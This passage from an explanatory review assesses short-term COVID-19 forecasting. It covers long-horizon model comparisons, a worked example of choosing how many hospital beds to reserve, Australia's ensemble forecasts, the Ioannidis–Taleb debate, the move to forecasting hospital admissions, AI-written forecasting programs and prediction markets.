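The comparison covers a single wave, with at most 18 forecasts per horizon, so it is weak evidence about which of the two methods is better in general. It is also not a fair test of mechanistic models as teams used them, since the better ones let transmission change. But it shows that a model with correct equations can forecast very badly when it leaves out the main cause of a peak. Using last week's deaths as the forecast would have been much more accurate.

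### Beyond four weeks

Transmission models should be more useful for forecasts further ahead, because immunity and behaviour change more over three months than over two weeks. Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, tested this with 490,210 weekly death forecasts from 61 models in the US hub. The forecasts were made between April 2020 and March 2021 and covered horizons of 1 to 20 weeks.

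The researchers divided each error by the local population and compared the model types with the naive baseline. Their regression included a separate effect for every combination of place, forecast date and horizon, so it compared each model only with others that forecast the same target. Forecasting easier targets therefore gave a model no advantage.

Ordinary compartmental models did worse than statistical models and ensembles at short horizons, but better beyond four or five weeks. One group of compartmental models, those that used "state resetting", did best on average at both short and long horizons. These models adjusted their compartments to the latest data before starting the forecast.

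Suppose a model fits the whole epidemic fairly well but gives 800 deaths for last week, when the authorities reported 1,000. If it predicts growth of 10%, it forecasts 880 deaths for next week. Resetting the model to the reported count raises the forecast to 1,100. A regression that starts from the latest count makes this correction automatically, which may be why simple methods compare so well with epidemic models over one or two weeks. Over ten weeks, an error in the starting point matters less than an error in the predicted course of the epidemic.

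Only 9% of the modelling groups, about half a dozen teams, used resetting. These teams may have forecast better for other reasons, and Rahmandad and colleagues say that resetting may be a sign of more sophisticated modelling. They also classified each team by its latest documented method, so they counted early forecasts from IHME's fitted curve as transmission-model forecasts. Accuracy still varied a lot within each type. Because they scored only the central forecasts, their results don't show which type had better intervals.

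To test their explanation, Rahmandad and colleagues built a small SEIR model called SEIRb. It resets its compartments and includes a feedback from deaths to behaviour. People become more cautious when deaths rise, which reduces transmission, and relax when deaths fall, which increases it again. Such a model can produce several waves without lockdown dates as input. They report that its accuracy was comparable to the best hub models' up to 20 weeks ahead, even though it ignores vaccination, variants and age.

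This is promising, but they designed the model after seeing which features had worked in the same year of the same epidemic. It has not been tested on forecasting a new wave in real time, which is harder. Models other than transmission models can also include the feedback. The Los Alamos forecasts, for example, drifted towards a constant number of cases because the team assumed that people respond to rising counts.

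A model that outperforms others at long horizons may still be inaccurate. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* compared seven models, each covering more than five countries. For models released in October 2020, the typical error grew from 1.0% after one week to 26.9% after 12 weeks. An error of 1% after a week is plausible only for total deaths to date, so the errors in new deaths must have been much larger. The best global forecasts at 12 weeks came from the University of Southern California's mixture of regression and epidemic model, with an error of 23.7%, and from IHME, with 24.6%. Eight weeks ahead, the models missed the date of peak deaths by 29 days on average.

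## How useful were the forecasts for short-term decisions?

A forecast helps a planner only if it arrives early enough to act on and leads to a better decision than the latest count would have. Accuracy scores don't measure either of these. A model can beat the naive baseline at predicting something nobody can act on. If a planner only needs to know whether admissions will rise, a mediocre forecast may be enough.

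### What each decision needs

The lead time of a decision is how long it takes to have an effect. The lead times in the table are rough, and they vary a lot between hospitals and countries.

| Decision | Lead time | What the planner needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Calling in staff, postponing operations | Days to two weeks | Patients in one hospital |
| Opening more beds | One to several weeks | Patients in ordinary and intensive care |
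| Moving ventilators or supplies | About a week | Which regions will need them most |
| Imposing restrictions | Two weeks or more | Admissions if nothing changes |
| Choosing vaccine trial sites | Two months or more | Infections near each site |

For staffing, the forecasts were often good enough. In the test by Béchade and colleagues, the median of 14 models missed the number of people in hospital by 14% one week ahead and 27% two weeks ahead, leaving out each model's worst forecasts. A manager can allow for a 14% error by adding a margin. But those were national counts, and a single hospital's numbers vary much more. Reich and colleagues also found that the published ranges sometimes contained less than half of the actual hospital admission counts for weeks at a time, so a manager could not rely on them to set the margin.

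Opening hospital beds takes longer, and the most accurate forecasts, the hubs' forecasts of deaths, were of little use for planning it because many of the people who will die next week are already in a bed. Bed planners need forecasts of admissions, which happen earlier than deaths and so give forecasters less warning.

Someone moving ventilators between states needs to know which states will be worst off. If every forecast is 30% too high, the ventilators still go to the right places. The hubs scored each state's forecast separately, so their results don't show how well the forecasts ranked the states.

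Forecasts are harder to use for decisions about restrictions, because a closure ordered today prevents few admissions in the first week. Most of the people who will be admitted by then have already caught the virus. The government therefore needs a scenario showing admissions in two to four weeks if it does nothing. It needs this most when a wave is growing, but Lopez and colleagues found that fewer than half of reported case counts fell inside the 95% intervals at such times. Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions reduce the accuracy* that forecasts are also less reliable because the government's decision changes the outcome.

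Vaccine trials need the longest forecasts. In the first large trials of the mRNA vaccines, participants received two doses three or four weeks apart, and the main analysis counted only cases that began at least one or two weeks after the second dose. Cases at a trial site therefore started to count four to six weeks after the first injections there, and opening the site took additional time. The hubs' case forecasts did not extend that far and were already poor at four weeks.

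### How many beds should a hospital set aside?

Suppose a hospital must decide today how many beds to reserve for COVID-19 patients in two weeks. Its forecast gives ten equally likely outcomes: 70, 80, 85, 90, 95, 105, 115, 130, 150 and 200 patients. The median is 100. An unused bed costs $1,000 for the week, and a missing bed costs $6,000 in transfers, overtime and worse care. If $Q$ is the number of beds and $D$ the number of patients, the expected cost is

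$$1000\,E[\max(Q-D,0)]+6000\,E[\max(D-Q,0)]$$

| Beds reserved | Average unused beds | Average missing beds | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (median) | 8 | 20 | $128,000 |
| 112 (mean) | 14.7 | 14.7 | $102,900 |
| 130 | 27 | 9 | $81,000 |
| 150 | 43 | 5 | $73,000 |
| 200 | 88 | 0 | $88,000 |

Reserving the median number of beds costs 75% more than reserving 150. The hospital should keep adding beds as long as the next one saves, on average, more than it costs. The 150th bed has a 20% chance of being needed, so it saves an average of $1,200 and costs $800. The 151st has only a 10% chance, so it saves an average of $600 and costs $900.

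In general, if an unused bed costs $c_u$ and a missing bed costs $c_m$, the best number of beds is the quantile

$$P(D\le Q)=\frac{c_m}{c_m+c_u}$$

Here that is 6/7, or the 86% quantile. The median is the right choice only when both mistakes cost the same.

The hospital therefore depends on a high quantile of the forecast, which many models got wrong. If an overconfident model has the same median but puts its 86% quantile at 115 patients, the hospital reserves 115 beds and its expected cost rises to $97,500, a third more than with the correct quantile. With an overly cautious model that puts the quantile at 200, the expected cost is $88,000. The weighted interval score (WIS) averages errors over many quantiles, so a model with a better WIS may still be less accurate at the quantile this hospital uses.

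Picking a high quantile works for a hospital only if the forecaster has not already erred on the high side for safety. Petropoulos and Makridakis chose to err on the high side, so a hospital that picked a high quantile of their forecasts would count the same risk twice.

The best number of beds to reserve also depends on the cost of an empty bed. If reserving a bed means postponing an operation that a patient badly needs, the cost might be $3,000 instead of $1,000. The best choice is then the 67% quantile, which is 115 beds. Much of the argument about whether COVID-19 forecasts did harm is about the size of this cost.

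### Australia's weekly forecasts

The most detailed account of officials using short-term forecasts comes from Australia. Four teams under government contract supplied an ensemble forecast of daily cases for each of the eight states and territories. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* evaluates about 100,000 of these predictions, made from July 2020 to December 2022 for up to 28 days ahead. Several of the researchers sat on the committees that advised the government.

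In September 2020 the state of Victoria announced that it would ease its lockdown in steps, as the 14-day average of cases fell below certain thresholds. Each model supplied 2,000 simulated paths of daily cases, so the researchers could estimate the probability of being below a threshold on any given date as the share of paths whose 14-day average was below it. They sent the state these probabilities throughout September and October. They could not have calculated them from forecasts in the usual hub format, because separate quantiles for each week don't show how one week's cases depend on the last.

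During the Delta wave of 2021, officials mainly used the forecasts to see how fast cases could rise if transmission went unchecked. The forecasts were fairly accurate, but this was closer to using them as scenarios than as predictions.

The forecasts were least accurate during the Omicron wave of January 2022. So many people were ill that food deliveries suffered and shoppers began panic buying, and officials urgently wanted to know when cases would peak. The forecasts put the peak about two weeks too late, and their intervals were too narrow. The researchers still consider them useful because the government learned from them that cases would peak within weeks. That seems fair for deciding whether to endure the shortages, but a two-week error is serious for someone scheduling staff.

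The forecasts were most valuable in June 2022. Forecasts using data up to 31 May predicted falling cases everywhere. On 16 June the researchers received genetic data from New South Wales, which let them estimate how much faster the BA.5 variant was spreading than its predecessors. They added this estimate to their mechanistic models, and the next forecasts predicted a rise in every state and territory while total cases were still falling. According to the researchers, these forecasts helped convince officials that the decline would not last. Cases began to rise later that month and peaked in July.

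The model with the best average score, an autoregression from Monash University, did not provide this warning. On days with at least one case, it scored about as well as the ensemble, and the three mechanistic models scored somewhat worse. An official who had followed only the autoregression would probably have missed the BA.5 wave until it appeared in the case counts.

The researchers also changed how they presented the forecasts. They drew a few simulated paths over the shaded interval because some readers could mistake its edge for a predicted path. To help officials judge how much to trust the latest forecast, they plotted old forecasts against the new data.

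All of this comes from the forecasters themselves. They produced 152 weekly reports in the period but had no capacity to formally assess how officials interpreted them. When a forecast's error matched the likely effect of a new policy, they counted the forecast as a success. This is defensible, since the models assumed policy would not change, but it makes a poor forecast easier to excuse.

### Use and benefit in Europe and the United States

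In Europe, models clearly reached policymakers, but the influential ones were often not short-term forecasts. In *Reflections On Epidemiological Modeling To Inform Policy During The COVID-19 Pandemic*, which covers seven western European countries, Jit, Ainslie and colleagues (2023) say that many models were decisive at key moments, such as the start of vaccination and the arrival of the Alpha, Delta and Omicron variants. At those moments, policymakers mostly needed scenarios showing what would happen under different policies. Models were also important for estimating the current situation. In March 2020, for example, modelling indicated that the United Kingdom had more than 100,000 cases when it had reported only 6,000.

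Many modellers sat on expert panels or task forces, but where modellers had no direct contact with policymakers, it was sometimes unclear how anyone used their results. Jit and colleagues, who are modellers themselves, distinguish a model's predictive success from its usefulness to the people it was made for. A useful forecast can turn out to be wrong, because a government that acts on a warning may prevent the predicted outcome. Usefulness is also harder to check than predictive success, and they look for it in evidence such as government policy statements.

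According to CDC's *Behind the Model*, case forecasts in the United States helped to guide the timing of restrictions and the allocation of medical resources. The article also reports that forecasts of hospital admissions supported decisions about extra staff, equipment and when to schedule elective procedures. It gives no example of a particular hospital or state that made a better decision as a result.

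To show that the forecasts helped, researchers would need to know what planners would have done without them. They could give forecasts to a randomly chosen half of a group of hospitals, then compare shortages and unused beds between the two halves. It would be cheaper to replay past decisions using a cost formula like the one above, once with a model's quantiles and once with the naive baseline's. The Australian and European accounts are good evidence that officials received forecasts and sometimes acted on them, but neither includes such a comparison, so they don't show how many shortages or deaths the forecasts prevented.

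Victoria's rule for reopening required the actual number of cases to fall far enough. The forecasts estimated when that would happen, which is a well-documented use. They could help people prepare for the likely date, but if they had been wrong, the state would still have waited for the real count to fall.

### "Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed"

In June 2020, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner published the best-known criticism of the forecasts, *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, which argued that the predictions had misled governments into emptying hospitals for waves of patients who never came. Officials in New York had warned that the state might need 140,000 hospital beds and 40,000 intensive care units with ventilators, but on 10 April it had 18,569 COVID-19 patients in hospital and 4,908 in intensive care. A model from Massachusetts General Hospital predicted more than 23,000 deaths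 within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died.

Ioannidis and colleagues said this caused harm. People with heart attacks stayed away from hospitals, doctors delayed cancer treatment, and hospitals in Tennessee expected to lose $3.5 billion in revenue by the end of June. The researchers blamed poor data, wrong assumptions, secrecy and the tendency of extreme forecasts to get more attention.

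Some of their examples are projections over a whole wave, so they are weak evidence about forecasts one to four weeks ahead. The New York example also shows how quickly exponential growth makes such projections useless. Officials had reported that infections were doubling nearly every three days. If the number of patients had kept doubling every three days, it would have grown from 18,569 to 140,000 in about nine days.

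The Tennessee example is closer to a short-term forecast. In early April, a model predicted that the state would need 15,500 beds at a peak around 19 April, about two weeks later. Within days, the same model's forecast fell to 1,232. The critics list 1,232 under "what happened", although it was only a newer forecast. Even so, a twelvefold revision in a few days counts against the model. The critics also cited the early IHME model's poor next-day forecasts of deaths.

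Their evidence on multi-model forecasts was weaker. In early June, eight models on the US hub's website predicted between 2,419 and 11,190 deaths in a single week about three weeks away. Some of those models must have been badly wrong, but their median could still have been accurate. The hub's ensemble later turned out to forecast deaths fairly well.

#### The replies

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, objected to the sweeping title. In *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, Gelman (2020) argued that IHME's flawed model did not represent more serious work. He pointed out that Ioannidis himself had estimated on 9 April that fewer than 40,000 Americans would die that season, a number the country had passed by early May. Gelman disclosed that he had worked with the lead researcher on one of the Imperial College models he was defending. He agreed with the critics that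 it was difficult to forecast well, especially to forecast a full range of outcomes.

In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) rejected both the forecasts and the criticism. They argued that a single-number forecast of a pandemic is a mistake even when it comes true, because the sizes of pandemics are "fat-tailed", meaning that a few enormous ones account for most of the deaths. They said governments should therefore prepare for the extremes, much as the Netherlands builds its dikes for the highest floods and not the average sea level. They also warned against waiting for better data, since by then it may be too late or too expensive to act.

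Part of this argument is mathematical. If a count grows at an average rate $r$ for $t$ weeks, it is multiplied by $e^{rt}$. Taleb and colleagues show that moderate uncertainty about $r$ can produce extreme uncertainty about the count. Suppose $r$ follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $m$ per week, so that $P(r>z)=e^{-z/m}$. The probability that the count grows more than $x$-fold is then

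$$P(e^{rt}>x)=x^{-1/(mt)}$$

The exponent $1/(mt)$ describes how quickly outcomes become less likely as they get more extreme. If it is 1 or less, the average outcome is infinite, and Taleb and colleagues treat outcomes as impossible to forecast in practice if it is 2.5 or less. With a mean growth rate of 10% a week, the exponent is 5 after two weeks, 2.5 after four and 1 after ten.

By this rule, their objection is much stronger for a forecast of the whole wave than for one of the next two weeks. The boundary isn't sharp, because with a mean growth rate of 30% the exponent is already 1.7 after two weeks. In reality, growth rates and populations are both limited, so the true average is always finite.

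They also argue that nobody can judge a forecast by its accuracy if people responded to it. This is a good defence of a three-month projection but a weak one of a two-week forecast of deaths, because most of the people who will die in those two weeks have already caught the virus.

#### The critics' answer

In the longer journal version, Ioannidis and colleagues replied to Taleb that serious modellers already use full probability distributions. They also objected to the evidence for fat tails, an analysis of 72 famous epidemics, because historians remember the large outbreaks and forget the thousands of small ones. They asked whether a government that prepares for the worst should plan for an event with a 0.1% chance or one with a 0.001% chance.

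They disagreed with Taleb mainly about the cost of precautions. He had compared precautions to wearing a seat belt or buying fire insurance. They replied that seat belts cost almost nothing, while a long lockdown was like insurance that costs more than the house. They argued that anyone who plans for the worst possible epidemic should also consider the worst possible consequences of the measures against it.

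In the hospital example, Taleb stresses the harm from having too few beds and the chance of 200 patients or more, which supports planning for a high quantile of the forecast. Ioannidis and colleagues stress the harm from leaving beds empty, which supports a lower one. Both positions require a well-calibrated range, and neither gives a planner a reason to use the median. *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), a summary from the organizers of the debate, describes the difference similarly. Ioannidis considers forecasts necessary but unreliable, whereas Taleb rejects single-number forecasts for such decisions.

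The journal version was also more conciliatory than its title. Ioannidis and colleagues admitted that Ioannidis's own forecast had failed, praised teams that published their predictions and data, and said that criticizing a model is far easier than building one. They proposed better data, public code and regular checks of each model's past performance. They warned against governments keeping forecasts secret and gave Australia as an example, though its weekly reports are now public.

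Later evidence partly supports each side. Chharia and colleagues, who found most case models worse than an assumption of no change, warned that publishing them on the CDC's website gave them official approval. This criticism does not apply to the ensemble's death forecasts, which beat the baseline at every horizon. The critics, who wrote before most of this evidence existed, advised judging models by their performance, which is largely what the hubs went on to do.

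### The move to hospital admissions

After the CDC withdrew its case forecasts, the US hub continued to forecast hospital admissions. The CDC's stated reasons are that hospitals report admissions widely, the numbers are usually large enough to forecast, and managers can respond to a surge by adding staff or delaying elective surgery. Admissions also depend less than cases on how many people get tested.

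Teams now forecast weekly hospital admissions for the current week and the next three, for the country and for each state and territory. They submit at least 23 quantiles for each forecast, so a planner can choose one based on whether overestimating or underestimating admissions would do more harm. The hub combines the forecasts into an ensemble by taking their median. In June 2025 it also began to collect forecasts of the share of emergency department visits due to COVID-19, and it added these to its published ensemble forecasts in February 2026.

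To use these forecasts, a hospital must estimate how many beds will be occupied, which depends on how long patients stay. If 70 people are admitted every week and stay for ten days on average, they fill 100 beds. If the average stay falls to seven days, they fill only 70. The hospital must also estimate its own share of the state's patients, which can change when a wave hits one city first.

Simple regression has done well on this target. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* lists UMass-ar6_pooled, an autoregression from the University of Massachusetts, among the top individual models of the 2024–25 season. Its name suggests that it uses the last six weekly counts and estimates one set of coefficients for all states. A model based on the renewal equation was also among the leaders, so the result doesn't show whether regression is better than mechanistic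 modelling.

### Forecasting models written by AI

The Google system described in that paper writes forecasting programs by trial and error. A language model receives a description of the task and a program, and rewrites the program to improve its score. The system keeps all the versions in a tree and usually builds on the better ones, but it can go back to an older version when a series of changes stops improving the score. For each period of the 2024–25 season, it chose a program based on scores for the previous six weeks.

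On past data, the system's forecasts had an average weighted interval score (WIS) about 10% lower than the hub ensemble's. But the system used data as of 1 May 2025, which included corrections that the hub's forecasters could not have seen.

The researchers also had the system rebuild eight of the hub's models from short public descriptions, and six of the new versions scored better than the originals. They then asked it to combine pairs of models. The autoregression from Massachusetts and a plain seasonal baseline from Carnegie Mellon University appeared most often in the successful combinations. One combination joined the autoregression to the renewal-equation model, so the forecast drew on both recent trends and a theory of how the disease spreads.

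Fourteen of these programs, ten of them combinations, beat the hub's ensemble. But this part of the test covered forecasts from only three weeks and included dozens of programs, so some would probably have beaten the ensemble by luck.

The live trial in 2025–26 is much stronger evidence because Google's team had to submit each forecast before the outcome was known, using only the data available at the time, without later revisions. According to Google Research (2026), the team began submitting weekly flu forecasts for every state in November 2025 and joined the COVID-19 hub and a new hub for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) late that year. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) lists Google's model among the contributors.

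*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ensemble of the AI-written models consistently matched or outperformed the hubs' ensembles, including for RSV, where there was little past data to learn from. Nicholas Reich, who runs the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19, was a consultant on the project and a co-author. His involvement matters less than it would for a private test, because the forecasts are on record and anyone can score them again.

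The main practical benefit may be lower labour costs. A hub needs dozens of expert teams, whereas an automated system could produce forecasts for individual counties or for a new disease without a team for each. But many of the AI-written models build on familiar methods and use similar data, so the trial doesn't show that they can predict a new variant or a sudden change in behaviour. The trial measured how accurate the forecasts were, not whether hospitals made better decisions.

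### Prediction markets

People can now bet on disease counts, and their bets imply a forecast. Traders can use news and local knowledge as soon as they learn of it, and they lose money if they are wrong. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) tested forecasts from Polymarket, a large betting platform, for influenza and measles, but not COVID-19.

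For influenza, 16 weekly markets forecast the running total of US hospital admissions per 100,000 people. The markets ranked in the bottom quarter of the models in the CDC's flu forecasting project, and the project's ensemble beat them on all three scores. On two of the scores, the best mixture of the ensemble and the market gave the market no weight. On the third, it gave the market 18%, which improved the score by less than 1%.

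The simple baseline in the title applies only to measles. In every month from January to April 2026, the markets' measles forecasts were less accurate than those of a standard time-series model that used only past case counts.

Dudley and Magdaleno say their method favoured the markets, because they averaged prices over the whole time each market was open, including late prices that reflected newer data. But the average also included early prices, some of which may have been older than the competing forecasts, so the advantage is less certain than they suggest. The samples were also small.

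Traders made at least one plain mistake. In the first flu market, they put almost 8% of the probability on totals below the one already reported, though a running total can't fall unless someone corrects it. An informed trader could easily have profited by betting against these outcomes, but not by much. A typical weekly flu market had $15,000 to $25,000 in trades, compared with about $3.7 billion for the 2024 US presidential election.
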